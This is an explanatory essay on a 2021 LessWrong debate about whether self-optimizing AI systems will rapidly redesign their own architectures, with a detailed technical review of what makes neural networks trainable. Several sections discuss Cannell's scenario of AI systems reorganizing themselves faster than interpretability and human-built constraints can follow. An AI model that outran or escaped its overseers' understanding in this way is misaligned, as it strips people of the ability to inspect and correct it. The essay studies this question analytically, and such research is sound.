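# Will self-optimizing AI systems change their architecture rapidly, or stay near a few designs that work?

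## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

A self-optimizing AI system changes its own architecture or learning rule, as well as the internal numbers that ordinary training adjusts. A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it has, how they connect and how large they are. Human researchers designed the architectures behind the early successes of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains networks with many layers. If AI systems take over that work, they might redesign themselves constantly or settle near a few designs that already perform well. Which of these happens matters for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents and how it produces the output. Interpretability methods take people time to develop, and some work only on certain designs.

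Two writers on AI safety, Jacob Cannell and Quintin Pope, argued about this question in December 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum. Cannell expected self-optimizing systems to reorganize themselves too fast for people to follow. Pope expected slower change, within a small part of the space of possible designs.

### Weights, architecture and attention

A neural network passes its input, such as text coded as numbers, through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. Large language models have billions of weights.

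Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. The network produces an answer to a training example, and a formula scores how wrong the answer is. Calculus gives the slope of this error L with respect to each weight w, and every weight then moves a little way downhill:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If the slope for one weight is 2 and η is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.02. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step, and a training run repeats the step many times. Practitioners often use a refinement such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately.

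None of these steps changes the architecture. Somebody has to decide beforehand how many layers the network has, how wide they are and what each one computes. Architecture search is any process, human or automated, that proposes architectures, tests them and keeps the better ones. An automated search might take an existing design as its baseline, train a few hundred variants, keep the best ten and vary those again.

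A design can do well in such a contest because it has high expressivity, meaning that it could compute a great deal with ideal weights, or because it has high trainability, meaning that gradient descent easily finds good weights for it. A network can be highly expressive but hard to train, in which case good weights exist but training never finds them.

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models since 2017, alternates ordinary feedforward layers with layers of attention. In attention, each position in a text looks up information from other positions. The text comes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares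 that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, write the whole operation as

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of one query. The product QKᵀ is a table with one score for every pair of tokens. A layer usually runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel.

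### Cannell's forecast

Jacob Cannell's *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, posted on LessWrong on 18 December 2021, begins with the history of computer vision. For years specialists hand-coded increasingly elaborate programs to recognize image features. In the 2010s deep networks that learn their own features displaced that work. Researchers then made the networks increasingly complicated, until the transformer, a simpler and more general design, became dominant in language processing and spread to other fields. Cannell saw the same pattern both times. Human designers add complexity, and then a simpler model that leaves more of the design to the machine replaces their work once there is enough computing power.

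In 2021, people still designed two components, the architecture and the variant of SGD. Research on automating both existed, but in Cannell's view it did not yet dominate. He extends the pattern to forecast that "in this new decade internal meta-optimization will take over". Meta-optimization here means optimizing the thing that does the learning. Eventually, models would reconfigure their internal architecture and learning algorithms while they run, as the data and available computing power change.

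Cannell differed here from an older picture of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. LessWrong's reference page *Recursive Self-Improvement* includes the view that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems built for the purpose. In Cannell's reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI risk, described in 2008 an AI that studies research papers and rewrites its own source code. Cannell thought the AI wouldn't need the papers, much as the program AlphaGo Zero relearned Go without human games, and that the network's circuitry would itself be the source code.

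Cannell drew five pessimistic predictions for safety research from the strong version of this forecast. The most relevant one here is that "Interpretability will fail". Constraints that people build into an architecture would also fail, because people would no longer be designing it. Teaching a system human values would become harder, progress would exceed exponential trends, and political coordination would probably break down.

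Cannell's confidence in these claims varies within the thread. A footnote to the post describes the wholesale replacement of human designs as possible but not inevitable. In a later comment, Cannell denied being convinced that interpretability is doomed and described the post as exploring "something of a worst case possibility". But the same discussion contains a flat prediction that the complexity of AI systems will explode. Cannell hedged more about interpretability failing than about complexity growing.

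### Pope's reply and Cannell's answer

Pope had published *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) on the same forum two days earlier. In it, Pope argued that neuroscientists had learned to read and influence brains surprisingly well under terrible working conditions, even though brains did not evolve to be readable. Pope inferred that designs that are both capable and interpretable exist and are easy to find.

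In the first reply to Cannell, on the day of the post, Pope applied this to self-optimizing systems. Pope expected them to develop specialized regions, as brains do, which would make them easier to analyze than a network that runs all its computation through one stack of layers. Pope also expected most existing methods of analysis to carry over with some adaptation. Cannell agreed that regional specialization helps, but thought the trouble would come from "a rapidly evolving architecture", perhaps scattered across many organizations, and the effort of keeping up with it, rather than from a static design. Cannell added that interpretability would look promising if development ended with something like a brain.

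Pope doubted that a self-optimizing architecture would change its internals as quickly or as often as Cannell implied, for two reasons. Brain architecture varies so little across species that a specialist in human brains can easily adapt to squirrel brains. And most advances in deep learning look to Pope like ways to "get out of SGD's way", or to make its work more convenient, rather than additions of complex new machinery. Pope thought it plausible that development ends with a handful of clusters in architecture space, each performing well on certain domains, and that further search "doesn't stray too far from those clusters". Architecture space is the set of all possible architectures, with some measure of how different two of them are, and a cluster is a group of good designs that lie close together in it.

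Cannell disagreed but declined to give the full reasons on a public forum. Hardware is part of the answer. A brain must fit its wiring into a fixed volume of tissue. A network on an ordinary computer is software, so it can widen its layers, add modules, copy the skills of other networks into itself or learn to predict how its own parts will train. Brains may therefore vary little for reasons that do not apply to machines.

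The other part of the answer accepts Pope's description of past advances but draws the opposite conclusion: "Getting out of the optimizer's way allows it to explore complexity beyond human capability." Cannell was drawing on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods backed by more computation keep beating hand-built knowledge. On Cannell's reading, those methods won by moving the design work, and the complexity, from people to machines, not by being simpler. The next step would be networks that generate other networks using rules that are also learned.

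Both accounts fit the history up to 2021. The transformer's architecture is simple, but its trained weights are enormously complicated, so Pope could cite the architecture and Cannell the weights. They disagree about what happens when the machine can learn the architecture too.

In the post, Cannell predicted that meta-optimization would take over during the 2020s. In a comment, he put the stage at which systems "evolve faster than we can understand" perhaps a decade or more away, but less than a century. The 2020s have several years left, so a lack of such systems in 2026 would weaken the forecast but not refute it.

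### Three claims that can fail separately

Pope's reply contains three claims, and each can be wrong while the others hold.

The slow-change claim is that a self-optimizing system rarely changes its architecture. A system that repeatedly revised its architecture at short intervals, with changes that lasted and improved it, would be evidence against the claim. Whether an interval counts as short depends on how long people need to understand one version, because Cannell worries that their understanding will fall behind. New models from human design teams are only indirect evidence, however often they appear.

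The word "architecture" needs one fixed meaning here, because the thread uses it loosely. In a footnote, Cannell treats every step of SGD as an update over an implied space of circuit architectures, and so as a limited form of self-optimization. If the circuits that form in the weights count as architecture, every network already redesigns itself continually during training, and the slow-change claim is false. The thread's discussion of brains has a similar ambiguity. Pope compared the inherited plan across species. Cannell replied that the brain already changes its internals faster than Pope implied, which makes most sense as a remark about a single brain as it learns, so both can be right. If architecture means the fixed plan, it does not change when the weights change, or when a network sends different inputs along different routes by a rule already in the plan.

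The cluster claim is about where searches end up, so it would be weakened if searches that were free to leave familiar designs repeatedly ended far from them, at designs that perform as well or better for the same computing budget. A search restricted to familiar parts cannot produce that result, so it provides only weak evidence for the claim when it stays near familiar designs. A search can also stay near them for reasons unrelated to quality, since chips and software suit the designs people already use and a new design gets less tuning than an old one. The claim also needs a limit on how many clusters count as "a handful", because it would gradually become false if every larger search found another good cluster.

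The last claim, about trainability, is that most advances help gradient descent and few add new machinery. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, are the usual example of such help. A series of major advances would count against the claim if they still helped when trainability was held equal, because the new designs could compute things the old ones could not. The transformer is a disputed case. One comment in the thread describes it as arguably just a matter of getting out of SGD's way. But Cannell pointed to expressivity when explaining attention to Pope, stressing that standard feedforward networks "completely lack the ability" to route and look up information according to the current input.

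Pope does not say how the trainability claim relates to the cluster claim, but the natural reading is that the first explains the second. If gains come mainly from suiting the optimizer, and the optimizer stays the same, then good designs will share the features that suit it, and a search will keep returning to similar designs. But many very different designs might suit gradient descent equally well. Cannell also forecasts that the learning algorithm will change along with the architecture, so the features worth having could change too. Pope's argument is strongest while systems still train with something close to SGD.

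Pope returned to the theme in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), writing that people had tried many alternative routes to capable AI and "Mostly, these don't work very well." Pope argued that the advances that do work usually combine well with existing methods, including those for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Pope expected that training from human feedback would still work on an architecture found by evolutionary search, and considered the remaining compatibility problems ordinary engineering. Pope also noted that the transformer, developed for language, handles images, audio and games almost unmodified. That would mean even fewer clusters than one per domain. But the 2023 argument about compatibility could hold even if the cluster claim is false, because a design might change a lot and still work with existing methods.

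### Speed and distance

The thread treats "changes quickly" and "changes a lot" as nearly the same thing. Suppose a system's architecture passes through the versions a₀, a₁, …, a_T over T units of time, and let d(a, b) be the distance between two architectures. The speed of change is the total length of the path divided by the time:

speed = [d(a₀, a₁) + d(a₁, a₂) + … + d(a_{T−1}, a_T)] / T

The cluster claim does not limit this number. It requires only that every version lie within some radius r of one of a few centers c₁, …, c_k. A system could revise its architecture every hour and remain inside one cluster, while a research field could keep one design for fifteen years and then replace it with an unrelated one.

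When a system changes quickly but stays within a cluster of designs, researchers can understand it mostly by rerunning tools they already have, which computers can do. A rare jump to a very different design makes those tools obsolete but leaves time to build new ones. Cannell worried about changes that are both fast and large.

The answer then depends on d, but Pope and Cannell never say how to measure it. People use at least three measures, often without naming them.

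The simplest measure counts the operations and connections someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one design into the other. Anyone with both designs can count these edits, but the total depends on what is considered a single operation. Swapping attention is one edit if attention is treated as one block, but may take several if it is treated as a dozen small steps.

Another measure is based on what the network computes: which outputs can depend on which inputs, how much the network can remember, and how its computing requirements grow with the length of the text. Designs that look different can be similar by this measure. When Pope described a system that routes parts of its input to different components, Cannell objected that this "sounds just equivalent to transformers", because attention already routes information by content.

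The measure most relevant to safety is whether methods of analysis that work on one design still work on the other. Pope calls a system interpretable to the degree that people can understand its algorithms in the abstract and change its internal states with predictable effects on behavior. Earlier research had located individual neurons tied to a particular fact, such as the capital of France, and had shown that suppressing them makes the model less likely to state the fact. To measure interpretability, Pope suggested averaging this effect over many facts, then retraining the model with different architectures and settings and comparing the averages. A large drop from one architecture to the next would mean that the tool worked much less well on the second. The average measures only one tool, though, and other tools may still work on a design where it fails.

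### A small edit with large effects

A change to attention shows how far these measures can disagree. Take one head of width 128 that reads 100,000 tokens, so that Q, K and V each have 100,000 rows and 128 columns. Softmax works on a whole row of scores at a time, so a standard head has to compute the scores before it can combine the values. Drop the softmax, set the constant √D aside, and only matrix multiplication is left, which permits a different grouping:

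(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

Computing the left side requires an intermediate table of 100,000 × 100,000 scores, or ten billion, while the right side requires only KᵀV, which has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries regardless of the text's length.

The saving matters most when a model generates text, because it produces one token at a time and computes each one from all the tokens before it. A standard head stores a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for every past token. For 100,000 tokens, that comes to 2 × 128 × 100,000 = 25.6 million numbers. The regrouped head stores 16,384, fewer by a factor of about 1,560.

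A model that writes text must also not look ahead, so each token needs a version of KᵀV that covers only the tokens up to that point. Katharopoulos and colleagues get this with a running sum, to which each new token i adds its own contribution:

S_i = S_{i−1} + φ(K_i)V_iᵀ and Z_i = Z_{i−1} + φ(K_i)

The function φ keeps the scores positive, and Z, which adds another 128 numbers to the memory, makes the shares add up to one again. This is linear attention, a family of variants that keep a memory of fixed size instead of a record of every past token. It gives different results from softmax attention, rather than the same results with less computation. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that φ would need infinitely many entries to match softmax exactly.

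The loss occurs even at width one, without φ. Let two tokens have keys 1 and 3 and values 5 and 4. A query of 2 gives scores of 2 and 6, so the shares are one quarter and three quarters and the output is 4.25. To compute this, the linear head needs to store only two sums, 1·5 + 3·4 = 17 and 1 + 3 = 4. A second text with keys 2 and 2 and values 4 and 4.5 has the same two sums, so the linear head will respond identically to both texts for any later query. A softmax head given the same query of 2 returns about 4.02 for the first text and 4.25 for the second.

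Only a few edits separate the linear design from the standard one. It replaces one function with a simpler one and moves the brackets in the formula, leaving the rest of the transformer layer unchanged. But the two compute very different things, because the standard design keeps a full record of earlier inputs, while the linear one keeps a summary that can be the same for different inputs. Test scores may not show this difference. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that the linear design performed similarly to standard transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

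The number of clusters also depends on the measure. Recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, read a sequence step by step and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that researchers had regarded transformers as fundamentally different from RNNs, but the running sum turns the edited transformer into one. If we group designs by how their memory works, the linear version would go with the RNNs, though it could stay in the transformer's cluster if we count edits.

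The answer depends on the analysis tool. Some methods use the table of shares to see which earlier token a head drew on. A linear head never forms that table when generating text, so an analyst would have to save the keys separately and reconstruct it. Other methods translate the numbers that pass between layers into words and don't need the table.

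## Whether advances in deep learning work by helping gradient descent

Pope expects slow change partly because Pope believes most advances in deep learning made things easier for gradient descent and few added complex machinery. Controlled experiments support that view for most standard parts of a modern network. Attention is the main exception, and a large one, because the switch to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gain that researchers have traced.

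### How gradients vanish and explode

Gradient descent adjusts a weight in an early layer based on how a small change in that weight would affect the error at the network's output. The chain rule of calculus gives this effect as a product, with one factor for each layer in between. If each of 50 layers shrinks a small change to 0.9 of its size, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the change gets through, and the early weights hardly move. If each layer enlarges the change by a factor of 1.1, the product is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a step of ordinary size overshoots. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

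In a real network each factor is a matrix. Recurrent networks suffer most because they multiply by the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence. Let λ be the absolute value of that matrix's largest eigenvalue, which determines how fast repeated multiplication grows or shrinks in the long run. Let γ be the steepest slope of the function that the network applies after each multiplication. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proves that gradients from distant steps must vanish if λ is below 1/γ. A λ above 1/γ is necessary for them to explode, but not sufficient. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still starts from the same product, since it follows from the chain rule and not from any particular design.

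One remedy is to choose starting weights that put the factors near 1. A unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight of variance σ², multiplies the signal's variance by nσ². With 500 inputs, a weight variance of 1/500 keeps the signal's variance the same from layer to layer, whereas 1.1/500 would multiply it by about 117 over 50 layers. But training then changes the weights, and this method does nothing to keep the factors near 1.

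A skip connection changes the factor itself. The layer outputs x + f(x) instead of f(x), so its derivative is 1 + f′(x). If f′ is a in one layer and b in the next, the product for the two is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The 1 comes from the route that bypasses both layers, and it stays in the product at any depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, write the general case, for an error E and the signal x at an early layer l and a late layer L, as

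∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l Σ f(x_i))

where the sum runs over the layers in between. The gradient could vanish only if the second term in the brackets came to −1, and they consider that unlikely to happen for every example in a batch at once. Skip connections don't prevent explosion, however. If f′ is 0.1 in every layer, each factor is 1.1 and the product over 50 layers is 117 again.

The same idea appeared earlier in the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write its memory c at step t as

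c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c_in

Here c_in is new content, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input. Along the direct path between memories, each step multiplies the gradient by f. After 50 steps, about 0.61 of the gradient remains if f stays at 0.99, compared with 0.005 if it stays at 0.9, so practitioners commonly start f close to 1. With both gates at 1, the new memory is the old memory plus the new content, which is a skip connection through time instead of depth.

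### Experiments that separate trainability from expressivity

A deeper network might do worse because it is harder to train or because it fits the training data too closely. He, Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two by measuring error on the training data in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, without skip connections, on ImageNet images. The 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. The 34-layer network also had a higher training error throughout, whereas a network that fits its training data too closely has a low one.

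A 34-layer network can compute anything that an 18-layer one can, because 18 of its layers could copy the smaller network while the other 16 passed their input along unchanged. Weights at least as good as the smaller network's therefore existed, but SGD did not find them. Adding skip connections, which brought no extra weights, lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, which was 27.88%.

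Vanishing gradients are probably not the whole explanation. The plain networks already used batch normalization, which keeps the signals at a steady strength, and He and colleagues verified that their gradients were a healthy size. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) offers another explanation, that the gradients of plain networks increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper. Such a gradient can have a normal size and still be a poor guide to which weight changes would reduce the error. Skip connections greatly reduce this effect. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by 3.54 without skip connections and by 1.51 with them.

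In 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that making a network more expressive could make it harder to train. They modified the skip connections of a 110-layer network that had a test error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. One version passed the skipped signal through a small layer of learned weights. Those weights could learn to leave the signal unchanged, so the new network could do everything the original could and more. But its test error rose to 12.22%, and its training error rose too. Another version put a learned gate on the skip connection. Its test error ranged from 6.91% to 12.86%, depending on the gate's starting value, and was lowest when the gate initially let almost all of the signal through.

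Halving the signal on the skip connections was just as harmful. The network had 54 blocks with skip connections, so the gradient on the direct route shrank to 0.5⁵⁴ of its size, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. One version failed to learn, and another still had an error of 12.35%. With the skip connections left unaltered and the block rearranged, a network of 1,001 layers reached an error of 4.62%.

Batch normalization also helps training, though probably not for the reason its inventors gave. It standardizes each layer's numbers across a batch of examples to mean 0 and variance 1, then rescales them with two learned numbers. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that this affects optimization without harming expressivity. The inventors argued that each layer has to keep adjusting as the layers before it change, and that normalization steadies its input.

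Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They added random noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one. They found that normalization made the error surface smoother, so the gradient after a step still resembled the gradient before it, and training could take larger steps. Several other ways of normalizing worked about as well.

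Recurrent networks with gates, such as the LSTM and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU), usually outperform plain ones. Collins and colleagues ran the broadest comparison to find out whether gated networks can compute more or are just easier to train. They compared six designs at depths of up to eight layers and tuned the settings for each case with hundreds to thousands of complete training runs. When memorizing random labels, every design stored roughly five bits per weight, and the plain network stored slightly more than the gated ones. When predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, all six performed almost identically for the same number of weights.

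The networks differed on tasks that are hard to learn, such as adding numbers written out as text. A plain single-layer network eventually solved these tasks, but only after far more tuning, and in deeper stacks only the gated designs succeeded. On a parenthesis-counting task tried with 1,000 random choices of settings, training diverged in 18.7% of runs for the plain eight-layer network, 4.0% for the LSTM and 3.2% for the GRU. Collins and colleagues concluded that the advantage of gates is "almost exclusively driven by trainability".

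One of the six designs was a plain recurrent network whose weight matrix starts as the identity, so it initially passes its memory along unchanged. It diverged in 44.6% of the eight-layer runs, so careful starting weights didn't replace gates here. Such weights have worked better in feedforward networks, where researchers have used them to train very deep networks without skip connections. This suggests that skip connections matter mainly for training.

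### What attention and mixtures of experts add

Gates didn't remove every limit of recurrent networks. Collins and colleagues also tested whether networks could reproduce an earlier input of random numbers. Every design succeeded only if each layer had at least as many units as there were numbers to remember. Better training doesn't raise this limit, because the limit comes from the size of the memory.

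Suppose a model reads a list of 1,000 names, each with an arbitrary number from 1 to 1,024, and must then recall the number for one name. It could be any name, so the model's memory must distinguish all 1,024¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, which takes 10,000 bits, or 10 per number. A list twice as long takes 20,000 bits, so any memory of fixed size is too small for some lists, no matter what the weights are or how people found them. Standard attention doesn't have this storage limit, because it keeps a key and a value for each token.

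In the 2021 LessWrong thread, Cannell contrasted attention with ordinary feedforward layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights that changes only during training. Attention builds its table from the text it is processing. By this account, attention adds a new kind of computation and does more than make training with SGD easier.

Attention helps gradient descent as well. In a recurrent network, the gradient between two tokens 50 places apart passes through 50 steps, while a single attention layer connects them directly. Attention can also process all the tokens of a training text at once instead of one after another, which makes better use of modern chips.

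The transformer has limits that better training can't remove. A 50-layer transformer applies 50 layers in sequence to produce each token, however long the text is, while a recurrent network that reads 100,000 tokens carries out 100,000 steps, each depending on the one before. Complexity theorists have proved that there are functions of long inputs that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute in a single pass. A model can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which amounts to more passes.

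Mixture-of-experts layers are a clearer counterexample to Pope's generalization. They replace one feedforward block with many, called experts, and use a small router to send each token to a few of them. With 64 experts of equal size and two in use per token, the layer holds 32 times as many weights as it uses for any one token. Collins and colleagues reasoned that if performance depends mostly on the number of weights, designs that do little computation per weight deserve attention, and they named mixtures of experts as an example. The router makes training harder because it has to learn to choose experts well and spread the work among them, but designers accept this difficulty for the extra capacity.

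### How much each innovation contributed

Counting innovations gives each one equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each one contributed to the efficiency of training language models. The gain from a new method is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of error. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that all innovations between 2012 and 2023 gave a combined gain of about 22,000.

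Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and changed one component at a time. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple function inside each feedforward layer) gave 1.17. Changing the step-size schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

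These gains don't multiply. If they did, a transformer with older choices for all four would have been 3.55 times less efficient, but it was only 1.33 times less efficient. Small improvements of this kind fall far short of a factor of 22,000.

The comparison of LSTMs with transformers came out differently, because the gap between them widened as the networks grew. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations in training, and let 1.9 be the part of the error that no model can remove. The fitted curves were

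transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Setting the two errors equal shows how much more computation the LSTM needs to match the transformer's error. The factor grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's computing budget, so it increases about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in that budget. The team measured a factor of 7.9 at a high level of error and 29 at a lower one. They extrapolated to a factor of 352 for an early style of transformer at 2023 budgets.

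The combined gain was a factor of 3,360. Because separate gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which isn't a change of architecture. The early and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093.

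The 72% depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed at its measured starting point. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. But in their sensitivity tests, the transformer and the better balance of size and data still accounted for most of the total.

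The comparison also doesn't show why transformers won. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the result can't come from better recall over very long texts. Training also sent the LSTM's gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common shortcut that prevents it from directly learning links between tokens farther apart. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from how easily each architecture can be trained.

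The method also leaves out evidence that would favor Pope. None of the tests removed skip connections from the transformer, and the LSTM had its own additive memory, so both models in the main comparison already had a path that protects the gradient. The 110-layer image network failed to learn without one. If a network can't reach the required error without a component, no amount of extra computation can replace it, so the component's gain has no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues note that normalization and step-size schedules make training more stable and reliable even where they save little computation.

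*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Patel and Han in September 2026, supports that reservation. They combined each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public training text and compared the results on fairly easy tests. Better text gave a gain of 12.0 over the whole period, while better models gave 3.7. But they argue that model research mainly helped by making larger budgets usable, because it dealt with vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and slow training. Their own runs were too small to benefit much from this.

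Researchers agree more on the overall rate of progress than on its causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of this progress comes from better data and that a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale account for much of the measured gain.

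Mixtures of experts may belong in that handful. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test them and used a twofold gain from earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but both come from work in which the advantage over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with the compute budget. If that is right, more of the progress is due to capacity, and less to easier training, than the 2023 accounting implies.

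### Optimizers that leave the architecture alone

Some advances help gradient descent without changing the architecture. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, AdamW, a version of Adam, trained the small transformer 1.67 times as efficiently as SGD. The two optimizers scaled almost identically, but SGD was less stable, and the team found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches of more than 128 examples.

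*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* reported in August 2025 that a newer optimizer, Muon, was starting to displace AdamW. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where the entries of Σ give the strength of the update in each independent direction. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which has the same directions but equal strength in all of them, so weak directions get steps as large as the few that would otherwise dominate. Switching from AdamW to Muon leaves the network's operations and connections unchanged, so any count of architectural edits would be zero.

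Cannell's forecast covered both the learning algorithm and the architecture, and a system that repeatedly improved its own optimizer would fulfill the part about the learning algorithm. People might still be able to study it with familiar tools, because its architecture would still be a known one, such as a transformer.

The main advances sort roughly as follows.

| Advance | Effect on training | Effect on what the network can do | Effect on computation |
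|---|---|---|---|
| Careful starting weights | Main benefit | None | None |
| Skip connections | Main benefit | Little by themselves, but they make great depth usable | Almost none |
| Normalization | Main benefit | Little or none | Small extra cost |
| Gates in recurrent networks | Main benefit | Slightly less storage per weight | Some extra cost |
| Adam and Muon | Main benefit | None | Fewer training steps |
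| Attention | Shorter gradient paths | Memory that grows with the text | Parallel training, but a high cost on long texts |
| Mixture of experts | More difficult | More capacity | Main benefit: few weights in use per token |
| Linear attention | Little | Loses exact recall on long texts | Main benefit |

Five of the eight advances in the table mainly help training, which supports Pope's generalization. The support is weaker when the advances are weighted by measured gain, because attention contributed the most and helps in several ways at once. The table also fits Cannell's interpretation. Skip connections, for example, are very simple, but they allowed networks to grow from at most 30 layers to 152 within about a year, and gradient descent learned circuits in those layers that nobody designed.

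### Whether good designs therefore cluster

Even if most advances do help gradient descent, good designs lie close together only if few kinds of design suit gradient descent, and the experiments support that only for the skip connections. Small changes to them ruined a 110-layer network. But the formula x + f(x) mainly requires that x gets through, which leaves the designer a lot of freedom in choosing f. In an image network, f is usually a pair of convolutions, which scan for local patterns, while in a transformer it is attention or a feedforward block. The LSTM carries its memory forward by a similar sum. All of these designs protect the gradient in the same way, yet they store and combine information very differently. Trainability can therefore explain why this additive path keeps returning, but it gives no reason for the rest of the network to stay the same.

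Many closely related designs perform about equally well. Collins and colleagues invented two recurrent networks for their study, and one of them was the easiest of all to train at eight layers. Santurkar and colleagues found several substitutes for batch normalization. These designs seem to form a cluster in Pope's sense, but they are so close in quality that a system could keep switching among them with little loss in performance.

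A participant in the LessWrong thread described spending days investigating disappointing accuracy that turned out to come from a faulty matrix multiplication routine. Gradient descent had compensated for the fault. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that quite odd designs can still be trained, and that more designs work than people use.

Searches may also stay near familiar designs if they change one component at a time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy for why their gains failed to multiply. The engine of a Model T may perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. If the components of a network fit one another in this way, most single changes will make the network worse, even where a different combination of components would work as well as the original. The search would then end up near its starting point and reveal little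 about other architectures.

Small trials can similarly miss a design whose advantage grows with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, which a search using only small trials would discard. Short trials also favor designs that learn quickly, regardless of how well they eventually perform.

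If this accounting is roughly right, progress has consisted of long periods of small refinements with a rare large jump. That is consistent with slow change on average, but not with a search that always stays close to existing designs. The change from LSTMs to transformers was large by most measures, and it produced the largest gain.

### What would change with a different optimizer

Pope's argument depends on SGD. A replacement for SGD could use gradients differently or not use them at all, and the two would have different effects on architecture.

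Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, so a gradient that is consistently 200 times too small still leads to a step of almost the normal size. Transformers trained with Adam still have skip connections, even though Adam corrects for small gradients in this way. If the gradients in deep plain networks resemble noise, rescaling doesn't help, because it only changes the size of the noise. Muon starts from the same gradients, so it can't recover information that they lack either.

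Second-order methods also measure how quickly the slope changes. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) notes that dividing the gradient by the second derivative could in principle reduce both vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose a weight w is multiplied by 0.005 before it reaches the output, and the error is ½(0.005w − 1)². At w = 0 the slope is −0.005, so a gradient step with η = 0.01 moves the weight by only 0.00005, while the error is lowest at w = 200. The second derivative is 0.005² = 0.000025. Dividing the slope by it gives −200, and subtracting that from w takes the weight to 200 in one step.

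Real error surfaces are not so simple, and a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ second derivatives, so practical methods have to approximate them. Still, an optimizer closer to this ideal would be able to train some designs that SGD can't. The results of Collins and colleagues support this. Their tuning program was in effect a slow, compute-intensive addition to the optimizer, and with enough tuning the plain recurrent network nearly matched the gated ones on several tasks. Better optimization therefore makes a design's ease of training matter less, relative to what the design can compute and the resources it needs to run.

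Without gradients, the argument from trainability would lose its basis. The product of factors and the features that protect it would no longer matter, although limits on memory and compute would remain. Pope partly anticipated this in the thread, conceding that analysts might need to find "a useful gradient-equivalent" if a system changed its optimizer too much, because some of their tools rely on gradients. Systems that learn their own rules for updating weights are the most direct test of that case.

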